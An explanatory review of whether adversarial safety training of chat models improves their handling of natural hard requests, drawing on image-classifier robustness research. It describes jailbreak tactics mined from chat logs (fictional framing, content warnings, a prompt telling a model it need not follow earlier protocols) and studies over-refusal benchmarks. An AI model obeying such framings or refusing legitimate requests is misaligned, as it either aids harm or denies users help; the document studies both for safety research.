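# Does training against adversarial users improve a chat model's behaviour on naturally occurring hard cases?

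## What are adversarial safety training and naturally occurring hard cases?

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because they make it fail, each paired with the correct response. Chat model developers use it mostly for safety. They gather requests from adversarial users (people or programs trying to get a model to break its rules) and train the model to handle them properly.

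A natural hard case is a difficult request from someone who is not trying to make the model fail. The wording may be ambiguous, the writer may be in distress, or the writer may need information for their job that would seem alarming if anyone else asked for it. Training on adversarial requests might also improve a model's behaviour on these cases. Researchers call this transfer, meaning that training on one kind of input improves behaviour on another. The training might also have no effect on natural hard cases or make behaviour on them worse, and the answer can depend on what counts as improvement.

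### How a chat model gets its safety behaviour

A language model is first trained to predict text. After this stage, which is the longest, it can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous ones. Developers then train it to do both, usually in two stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains a model on prompts paired with example answers until it produces similar answers. Some prompts ask for something harmful, and their example answers are refusals. Models now write many of these examples. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. A model receives a safety-related prompt, the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains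 on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the prompt, so the trained model has to recall the policy without being shown it.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, a rater scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people, from a "reward model" that imitates people's ratings, or from a model that checks the answer against written rules. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) call tuning on human preferences, including its AI-feedback variants, the standard way to make models less willing to comply with harmful requests. In the older OpenAI scheme, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the reward on safety prompts depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Such a reward carries little information about how good a permitted answer is.

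If a developer ran both stages only on plainly worded requests, the resulting model would refuse a direct request for a bomb recipe but might still supply the recipe to a user who wrapped the request in a story about a chemistry teacher. The wrapped version is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Red-teaming is the search for failures like this one. Testers attack the model, pair each prompt that worked with the response the model should have given, and add the pairs to the training data. Then they attack the retrained model.

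The attackers can be recruited workers, search algorithms, other language models or ordinary users. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) searched two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and found 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. Nobody had instructed the users to attack a model. The researchers then used GPT-4 to identify about 105,000 instances of jailbreak tactics, which they grouped into 5,688 clusters. Some users put a content warning before the harmful text, and others framed the harm as a joke. Jiang and colleagues used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, a public training set.

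### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Research on image classifiers supplies an exact statement of the idea:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the correct response to it, and *D* is the source of the training examples. The allowed set, *A(x)*, contains every altered version *x′* that the adversary may submit in place of *x*. The model *f* has parameters *θ*, the numbers that training adjusts, and *f<sub>θ</sub>(x′)* is its output on the altered input. The loss *L* measures how far that output is from *y*. Working from the inside out, one finds the altered input with the highest loss (max), averages that loss over the training examples (𝔼), and chooses the parameters that minimise the average (min).

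For images, *A(x)* is typically every picture that differs from *x* by no more than a tiny amount at each pixel, and a computer can search it fairly efficiently. For language, the set would be every rewording of a harmful request that still asks for the same harmful thing, so that refusal is always the correct response. Nobody can list all those rewordings, so red-teaming substitutes for computing the inner maximum. It finds bad inputs, but not necessarily the worst ones.

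Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts, sampled 64 responses to each from the model they meant to train, and used a vote of three classifiers to label each response harmful or safe. They measured a prompt's difficulty as the share of its responses that were harmful. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, 2,607 prompts never drew a harmful response and five always did. The remaining 2,388 were usable because each had drawn at least one harmful response and at least one safe response to train towards. Training on the hardest of these is a rough but practical approximation of the max.

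The formula also shows a gap in this kind of training. If every request in *D* is harmful, then refusal is the correct response inside every allowed set, and a model can reduce the loss by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak. Nothing in the sum penalises it for refusing harmless requests that resemble one. Gupta and colleagues found that refusals of such requests rose after training on harmful prompts alone. Adding harmless examples to *D* penalises these refusals.

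### Hard requests that no adversary wrote

Three invented messages give an idea of what natural hard cases look like.

- "How much antifreeze does it take to kill a dog?" The writer may have just found a puddle under the car and a dog licking its lips, or may have a grudge against the neighbour's dog. The words fit both.
- "I haven't slept in four days and I can't see the point of any of it. Please don't just give me a phone number." No information here is dangerous. The difficulty lies in judging how much danger the writer is in, and in replying in a way that keeps the person talking.
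- "I'm a toxicologist writing up a fatal colchicine poisoning. What blood concentrations have published cases reported, and how far do they drift after death?" The request is routine for the profession. The model cannot check that the writer belongs to it.

The antifreeze question is a dual-use request, meaning that its answer could serve legitimate or harmful ends and the asker's intent is unclear. The toxicologist's message is nearly one too, because anybody can type "I'm a toxicologist". The sleepless writer's message is not dual-use, and getting very good at spotting concealed malice would not obviously help a model respond to it.

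None of these users was searching for a weak point in the model. Their messages are hard because the model lacks context or because a clumsy reply does damage, whereas the min-max formula describes inputs that someone optimised to be hard. Both kinds of input may still require some of the same skills. A model that has learned to look past the wording to the underlying request should do better with both a disguised request for a bomb recipe and a question from a frightened dog owner.

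### Harmful answers, over-refusals and poor answers

A model can fail on such requests by giving a harmful answer, one that materially helps someone do damage or itself hurts the reader. The usual measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer.

A chat model can also fail by over-refusal, which means refusing a request it should have answered. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for cases where the model declined to give a helpful response even though a safe and plausible answer was available.

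The remaining failures are poor answers that are neither harmful nor refusals. The toxicologist gets a paragraph explaining that colchicine is dangerous, or a concentration that is wrong by a factor of ten. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models refuse, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a model may also silently reinterpret a request as a harmless one and answer that instead. They observed models announcing a refusal and then supplying the answer, or agreeing to answer and then not doing so, so they graded each response on whether it delivered all of the requested output, a recognisable part of it, or none.

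Many studies record only whether the model refused, and the refusal rate can improve while the answers get worse. Suppose one model refuses 20 of 100 hard but legitimate requests, answers 75 well and answers five badly. Another refuses only five, but answers 65 well and 30 badly. Scoring only refusals would rank the second model higher, even though it answers ten fewer requests well. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of needless refusals, counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". That was reasonable for a test meant to detect refusals, but it means that a low refusal rate on XSTest is not evidence of good answers.

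Finer scales help only up to a point. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. Its headline score gives partial compliance the same credit as full compliance on harmless prompts and the same credit as refusal on harmful ones, so a model that gave a safe but partial answer to every prompt would score 100% on both. Yuan and colleagues come closer to measuring the quality of answers by grading helpfulness from 1 to 4, separately from safety, and averaging it only over the responses judged safe.

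The antifreeze question shows why the quality of a reply should be measured separately from whether the model refuses. A good reply would tell the writer that even a small amount can kill, that treatment works only if it starts within hours, and that they should call a vet or poison line now. The dog's owner needs this information, and it would be of little use to a poisoner. A count of refusals would not distinguish this reply from one that gave only a dose in millilitres per kilogram, since both would count as compliance.

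Even refusals are hard to count accurately, because programs that look for stock phrases can misclassify replies. Röttger and colleagues' phrase-matcher scored GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". A count can also combine refusals from different parts of a product. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) separates three layers: a classifier that blocks the request on the provider's side, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished output. Across 7,664 test prompts in August 2026, the classifier stopped 794 requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Adversarial training of the model directly affects only the refusals the model writes, so the refusal rate for a whole product can mislead readers about what the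 training did.

### What the main tests contain

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Röttger and colleagues wrote them by hand, with some help from dictionaries and GPT-4. Each is a single English question that sounds dangerous but is clearly safe. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or figures of speech. Others are about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues also made small edits to the safe prompts to create 200 unsafe ones, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe prompts help identify models that do well on the safe ones by complying with everything.

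Röttger and colleagues expected people to use XSTest's words with double meanings every day, but called its questions about fictional characters' private data and about discrimination against nonsensical groups "more contrived". The test has also become easy for current models. Jordan found that six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry in a database of benchmark results lists the test as saturated.

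OR-Bench uses prompts written by a model instead of by hand so that it can be larger. Cui and colleagues reasoned that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals, so they generated borderline prompts instead. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each into five versions intended to be harmless but to trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe. A prompt they flagged could still be included if another model's answer to it was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several of the strongest models of the day refused. It also has 600 toxic prompts to check for models that answer everything. Unlike XSTest, the hard subset still separates current models.

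Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% would still be harmful after it. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Selecting prompts that good models refuse would tend to select these harmful ones, so unless later checks removed them, some of the over-refusals on the hard subset may be correct refusals.

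FalseReject uses one model to write prompts meant to provoke refusals and another to judge whether they are actually harmless. It keeps a prompt only if at least one model from a pool refuses it. Zhang and colleagues' comparison lists XSTest and a similar set, OKTest, as written by people, and OR-Bench, FalseReject and PHTest as generated by models. In all five sets the imagined user is innocent, but the prompts' authors, human or model, were looking for failures. The prompts are therefore adversarial inputs, even though the correct response is to answer them, and they only approximate what a dog owner or a toxicologist would type.

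WildJailbreak, which Jiang and colleagues built from users' tactics, is mainly a training set, though it has a held-out test portion. Its roughly 262,000 examples are divided into four parts.

| Part | Prompt | Target response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful | A plain request for something harmful | Refusal | 50,050 |
| Direct benign | A harmless request with alarming keywords or a sensitive topic | Answer | 50,050 |
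| Adversarial harmful | A direct harmful request, rewritten with two to seven jailbreak tactics | Refusal | 82,728 |
| Adversarial benign | A direct benign request, rewritten by the same method | Answer | 78,706 |

The last part consists of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, which are harmless requests written as jailbreaks. In one example, the user asks why left-handed people face bias in some trades, but calls them "southpaws" in a coded language and tells the model that it need not follow its earlier protocols. The jailbreak tactics came from real users, but GPT-4 wrote the underlying requests, and GPT-4 and Mixtral applied the tactics to them. Few people with a sincere question about left-handedness would phrase it this way. These prompts are good for testing whether a model refuses on form alone, but they have little in common with the three messages above.

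Samples of production traffic come closest to natural cases. Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 anonymised safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and had a model sort them by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) searched two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and compared how often users continued after each response. This comparison captures a harm to real users that invented prompts cannot measure, although a user who continues has not necessarily received a good answer.

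Logs of real traffic have a drawback too, because they record what people typed but not why. Whether a request is a natural hard case depends on the writer's aim, which somebody has to guess. Yuan and colleagues' classifier was given only the prompt, and they report that it tended to label arguable dual-use requests as malicious. The logs also include adversarial requests, since Jiang and colleagues found their thousands of jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

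## Does adversarial training help image classifiers on natural changes in their data?

Testing a chat model on natural hard cases means guessing what the people who wrote the prompts wanted. Image classification avoids this problem because a photograph of a goldfinch has the same correct label whoever took it. Researchers have also compared hundreds of image classifiers at once, with and without adversarial training, which reveals patterns that might not appear in a test of a few models.

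An attack on a classifier adds a faint pattern to an image, computed to make that classifier mislabel it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that such a pattern exists for virtually any image a network classifies correctly, and that a person may not be able to see it. Random noise has to be very strong to cause the same errors. In adversarial training, developers compute new patterns as the network learns and train it on the altered images.

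Photographs also vary without any attacker's involvement. For example, an object may be half hidden or photographed from an unusual angle. A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that comes from how people gathered the data. A synthetic shift comes from editing existing pictures, for instance by adding noise, simulated fog or an attacker's pattern.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

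*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the main study of whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. It tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, all based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 that developers had tried to make robust (by adversarial training, among other methods) and 30 trained on much more data than usual. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a second test set collected to reproduce the original, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles and against different backgrounds.

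Comparing accuracy on the shifted pictures alone can mislead, because a model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual ones too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

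To correct for this, they drew a line through the results of the standard models. The line gives β(*x*), the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a standard model with accuracy *x* on ordinary data. (They fitted it on a logit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%.) Effective robustness is the distance above or below that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

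Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose, with invented baselines, that standard models typically score 60% on shifted data if they score 80% on ordinary data, and 76% if they score 90%. The 80% model, which scores 75% on shifted data, has an effective robustness of 75 − 60 = 15 points. The 90% model has none, because its shifted score of 76% is what we would expect from a standard model.

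High effective robustness doesn't make a model better to use. A training method could lower accuracy on both tests and still move the model above the line, if shifted accuracy fell by less than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculated relative robustness, which compares a model before and after the change in training:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

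Relative robustness is the change in a model's accuracy on shifted pictures when a robustness method is applied. If a developer had turned the 90% model into the 80% model by adversarial training, relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The developer could truthfully report 15 points of effective robustness, but users would see slightly more errors on shifted pictures and many more on ordinary ones. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

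### Little transfer to new photographs

Among standard models, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Most models built for robustness stayed close to the same trend.

Adversarial training helped one ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) against attacks but did little for it on natural changes. Averaged over the study's attacks, it labelled about 60% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller relative. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was nearly identical, at 0.53 and 0.46 points. The adversarially trained model also labelled only 62% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

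The pattern held across the non-standard models. Effective robustness to attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a model's score on one was essentially useless for predicting its score on the other. The correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. They did not intend this as an argument against research on attacks, which are a security problem in their own right.

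Larger and more diverse training sets were the main exception. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had 2.1 points of effective robustness on these new test sets, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. But the effect was small and unreliable, and one network trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had −0.23 points. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data cut the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

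It isn't clear which property of the larger datasets helped. When Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Reducing the number of categories had the same result. More pictures of the same kind may therefore not be enough, but the benefit might appear only in datasets larger than ImageNet, which this experiment did not test.

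### Neighbouring video frames and drawings

Adversarial training did better on video. Researchers built two datasets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, by taking a central frame from each clip and up to 20 neighbouring frames that looked much the same to a person. A model's ordinary accuracy was its score on the central frames. Its shifted accuracy was the share of clips for which it labelled every frame in the group correctly.

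Taori and colleagues reported the following averages for adversarially trained models, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Effective robustness, all models | Effective robustness, ResNet-50 only | Relative robustness, ResNet-50 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 6.7 | 4.3 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 4.9 | 3.9 | −0.7 |

The positive and negative numbers are compatible because they use different baselines. Effective robustness compares the adversarially trained model with a hypothetical standard model that is equally accurate on the central frames. Relative robustness compares it with the actual ResNet-50 that the developer could have used instead, which was more accurate on those frames. Combining the two definitions gives:

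$$\tau(f') = \rho(f') - \rho(f) + \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big]$$

The bracket is the change in shifted accuracy expected from the change in ordinary accuracy alone. If the original ResNet-50 lies on the line, so that ρ(*f*) is zero, the ImageNet-Vid-Robust figures imply a bracket of about −12.8 points. Adversarial training recovered 4.3 of those points, so the model's shifted accuracy was still 8.5 points lower than the original's. On YTBB-Robust, the corresponding loss was about 4.6 points, and the training recovered nearly all of it.

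The gain in effective robustness makes sense because neighbouring video frames, like the original and altered pictures in adversarial training, differ by changes that a person barely notices. The correlation between accuracy under attack and effective robustness was 0.84 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 on YTBB-Robust.

Some adversarially trained models also did well on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. On ImageNet-R, a test set of such pictures, one model improved on its original by both measures, with 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness. Its developers had also added layers that remove noise from the network's internal features, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. Taori and colleagues found a similar benefit on sketches and left the reason open.

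The results therefore depend on the kind of natural shift. Adversarial training helped most clearly where the new pictures differed from familiar ones in a way the training had taught the network to ignore. An owner's question about a dog and antifreeze is not a slightly altered jailbreak, so the ImageNetV2 result is probably a better guide for chat models than the video-frame result.

### Pictures selected because a model failed

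ImageNet-A falls between natural and adversarial data. Its pictures are unaltered, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) chose them because a classifier misclassified them.

The researchers downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo for 200 ImageNet categories, then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. If either network labelled any crop correctly, or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence, they threw the picture out. They also limited how often any one confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx. Finally, graduate students picked out clear pictures that showed only one of the categories. The researchers started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, had 8,925 left after the ResNet-50 filter and 1,452 after limiting repeated confusions, and kept 80.

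The dataset has 7,500 pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people label about 90% of them correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal pictures from the same categories. Many errors came from relying on background cues, such as labelling a picture "hummingbird" because it showed a feeder.

An adversarially trained model scored 1.68%, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50. This is weak evidence that the training did harm, because the difference is only about 37 pictures out of 7,500. The selection of pictures had also pushed the ordinary network's score close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing among the 200 categories, which left little room for a further decline.

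Selection also exaggerates differences between stronger models. Taori and colleagues found that the relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A bends sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Less accurate models scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above the bend each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. Much of this bend comes from the filtering, because a new network can gain quickly just by making different mistakes from the network used to choose the pictures. After Taori and colleagues adjusted for the bend, they found no correlation between robustness to synthetic changes and performance on ImageNet-A.

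Hendrycks and colleagues did show that the pictures are hard for more than one family of networks, including transformers, which process images very differently from ResNet-50. But using the scores to compare training methods is a problem, particularly when one of the models was used to select the test pictures. The hard subset of OR-Bench has the same problem, because the chat models whose refusals were used to select its prompts will look worse on it than on borderline requests in general.

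### Better features for new tasks

A network can be worse at its original task and still have learned something useful for another. Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one task to a new one, using labelled examples of the new task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks to 12 other classification datasets.

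The first experiment froze each network and trained only a simple linear classifier on its internal features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a label. The adversarially trained networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5%. Some other gains were tiny, including 0.06 percentage points on a dataset of textures.

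The advantage of adversarially trained networks over ordinary ones shrank when the whole network was retrained on each new task. The largest gain was three points, on CIFAR-100, and on four of the datasets the two kinds of network scored within 0.2 points of each other. Adversarially trained networks were also better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects in a picture.

Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness and ordinary accuracy each improve transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy. When they held the strength of adversarial training fixed and varied the network's design, higher ImageNet accuracy went with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy, as it does for ordinary networks. The right balance differed between tasks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 benefited from training against fairly large changes to the pictures, while for the other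 datasets the best limit on the size of the changes was about ten times smaller. This may be because training against large changes teaches a network to ignore fine details that some tasks need to tell categories apart.

These experiments are good evidence that adversarial training can produce useful features. They don't show that it helps on a natural shift by itself, because Salman and colleagues trained every network further on labelled pictures from the new task. They also chose the strength of adversarial training separately for each dataset. The chat-model equivalent would be to train a model against jailbreaks, train it again on good replies to people in distress, and find that it learns faster or better than a model without the jailbreak training. That finding could be useful, but it wouldn't show that jailbreak training improves those replies by itself.

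### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Adversarial training usually uses only altered pictures, and leaving out unaltered ones causes much of its loss of accuracy on them. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a medium-sized network, EfficientNet-B3, this way and got 78.2% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, against 81.7% with ordinary training. Training on altered pictures first and unaltered ones afterwards recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 lost points. With the larger EfficientNet-B7, the same sequence scored 0.3 points higher than ordinary training.

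Their method, AdvProp, uses both kinds of picture throughout. It adds the two losses together:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\epsilon\in S}L(\theta,x+\epsilon,y)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures, and the second is the usual adversarial loss, with *S* as the set of allowed changes. Earlier researchers had tried this mixture on ImageNet and lost accuracy. Xie and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the average and spread of the current batch of pictures. Altered and unaltered pictures produce different averages, so figures computed from both suit neither. AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds and shares the rest of the network. After training, the developer discards the normalisation layers for altered pictures.

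With AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 rose from 84.5% to 85.2% on ImageNet and gained seven points on ImageNet-A. It also did better on artificially corrupted and restyled pictures. The result shows that training on adversarial examples need not reduce ordinary accuracy. It is weaker evidence of extra robustness on natural pictures, because the higher ImageNet accuracy would already predict most of the gain on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found a rise of eight points on ImageNet-A for every point of ordinary accuracy, so a gain of 0.7 points would predict about 5.6 of the seven. This calculation is rough because they measured ordinary accuracy only on the 200 categories in ImageNet-A. Smaller networks gained much less on ImageNet-A, with EfficientNet-B3 going from 17.9% to 18.0%.

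The evidence for AdvProp is stronger on ImageNet-R. In Taori and colleagues' tests, an AdvProp model had the highest accuracy of any model trained without extra data, at 57.8%, and 7.5 points of effective robustness. However, AdvProp requires much more computation than ordinary training, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) proposes a version that needs less.

The closest equivalent for chat models is to train on ordinary requests alongside adversarial ones, with a good answer as the target for each. AdvProp suggests that the mixture matters a lot, and that a bad result from training on attacks alone is little evidence of what attacks can contribute to a broader training set.

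### Evidence since 2020

Later benchmarks have mostly supported the 2020 conclusion. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models, including transformers, on seven shifted datasets. For a given network design, adversarial training improved resistance to attacks but lowered performance on most of the shifted datasets, while pre-training on larger datasets improved it. Adversarially trained networks relied more on shape, as people do, but the features they learned still generalised poorly to real-world shifts. These comparisons did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so they measure something closer to relative than to effective robustness, and some of the harm probably reflects adversarially trained models being less accurate in general.

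*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a larger benchmark, tested whether models stay resistant to attacks when the data changes. It covered 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, and measured their accuracy on attacked pictures that came from new sources or had added corruptions. Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points for one group of models trained on CIFAR-10 and by 27 points for the ImageNet models. The most attack-resistant CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.8% to 44.5%. For most shifts, performance on new data was linearly related to performance on familiar data, much as it had been for the standard models in 2020. Li and colleagues extended that line to predict that existing training methods could reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet pictures.

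Later evidence also supports training on broader data, though with similar limits. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that pre-training on ImageNet raised one method's average score on real-world datasets from 48.9% to 65.9%. Large general-purpose models did well on datasets built to contain a specific shift but were often less effective on real-world ones.

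Adversarial methods have given better results when the adversary is allowed to make different kinds of changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes replacing tiny changes to pixels with realistic changes in viewing conditions. A generative model first learns from data how pictures vary under those conditions. Training then searches that range for versions the classifier gets wrong. This changes only the allowed set *A*(*x*) in the min-max formula. The resulting classifiers were more robust to natural variation, including variation more severe than any in their training data, and the learned model of variation could be reused on other datasets. However, the developer must know in advance which kinds of variation matter and have data from which to learn them.

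*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a positive result, though outside vision. Its recordings may contain several species at once, which makes the task rather different from giving a photograph one label. The result is therefore better evidence that the 2020 finding may not extend to every kind of data than that the finding was wrong about images.

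Recent theory suggests one reason for the mixed record. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simple classifier with one genuine and one spurious feature. When the spurious feature was only moderately reliable in training, training against attacks that could change every input value by the same small amount reduced the classifier's dependence on it. When the spurious feature was almost always right, this benefit remained only if the genuine feature was easier to learn. They tested these predictions on artificial data built to match the theory, so it is not yet clear how well the predictions apply to networks trained on photographs.

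## When should worst-case training help on inputs that no adversary wrote?

Adversarial training helped image classifiers with neighbouring video frames but did almost nothing for newly collected photographs. One argument for expecting transfer depends on two conditions that natural inputs often fail to meet.

Take a training example *x* with correct response *y*, and let *A(x)* again be the set of altered inputs the adversary may choose from. Suppose that a natural input *z* belongs to *A(x)*, and that its correct response is also *y*. Then:

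$$L\big(f_\theta(z),\,y\big)\ \le\ \max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)$$

Because *z* is in *A(x)*, the model's loss on *z* can't exceed its maximum loss over *A(x)*. Adversarial training reduces that maximum, and so lowers an upper bound on the loss on *z*.

Some natural hard cases do meet both conditions. For example, a fifteen-year-old writing a thriller might ask for a working explosive recipe to make a scene more realistic. He isn't trying to trick the model, but his message is one of the rewordings an attacker might try, and the model should withhold the recipe from both. If it withholds the recipe even for the most effective of those rewordings, it will also withhold it from him.

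The inequality only puts an upper limit on the loss on *z*, so reducing the worst-case loss need not reduce the loss on *z*. Suppose ordinary training gives a loss of 0.1 on *z* and 0.9 on the worst input in the set. Adversarial training could cut the worst loss to 0.3 while raising the loss on *z* to 0.3, and the inequality would still hold. Something similar happens with photographs. An unaltered picture belongs to its own allowed set and has the right label, so it fully meets both conditions, yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 tested by Taori and colleagues labelled fewer unaltered pictures correctly than an ordinary one.

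For chat models the ceiling is also uncertain, because red-teaming may miss the worst rewordings.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, extended the argument from single inputs to whole datasets. They measured the distance between two datasets by how far the inputs in the first must move to turn it into the second. Suppose a model's loss changes by no more than ε, on average, when an attacker moves each training input by up to 2*r*. Then on any new data within distance *r*, the model's loss differs from its training loss by at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. For photographs, that term is enormous at any realistic number of training pictures, so the theorem explains why adversarial training tends to help on nearby data but doesn't supply a usable figure. In their experiments, adversarial training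 improved results on corrupted pictures and on several text datasets that differed from the training data.

### Natural inputs that the argument does not cover

Yi and colleagues' bound gives no useful guarantee when the new data is far from the training data. Their example is ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions, where nearly every pixel differs from a photograph of the same object. Some adversarially trained networks did well on ImageNet-R anyway. Adversarial training can therefore help on inputs outside the allowed set, but the coverage argument gives no reason to expect it.

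*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction. Worst-case training is largely sufficient for small attacks, which keep the test data close to the training data. When a correlation between two features changes, the new data can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and generalizing to it requires some other assumption.

The message from the person who hasn't slept in four days is clearly outside the set, because it isn't a disguised version of any harmful request. A developer could therefore train against every possible jailbreak without putting any upper bound on the loss for that message.

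Enlarging the allowed set can take in more natural inputs. However, even when the labels stay correct, too large an attack budget in training can harm performance on unaltered data, according to a bound derived in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025). A larger set is also more likely to contain inputs whose correct answer differs from the original input's.

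Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced such inputs for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels could make people read a 3 as a 5, while a robust classifier still labelled it a 3. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 could not alter its correct answer. The researchers then made changes within that limit by hand, and people assigned 88% of the resulting images to a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human labels on only 12% of these images, and on 60% of the images from an automated version of the attack. The guarantee still held, but it rested on the mistaken assumption that a change of that size leaves the digit the same.

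MNIST is an extreme case, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained models to resist changes that large. They also proved a more general result about any measure of distance that places each input closer to every input with the same label than to any input with a different label. Constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task, because one could use it to classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

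Rewordings of a harmful request pose the same difficulty. To list the rewordings that the model should still refuse, a developer must already be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the skill the training is meant to teach.

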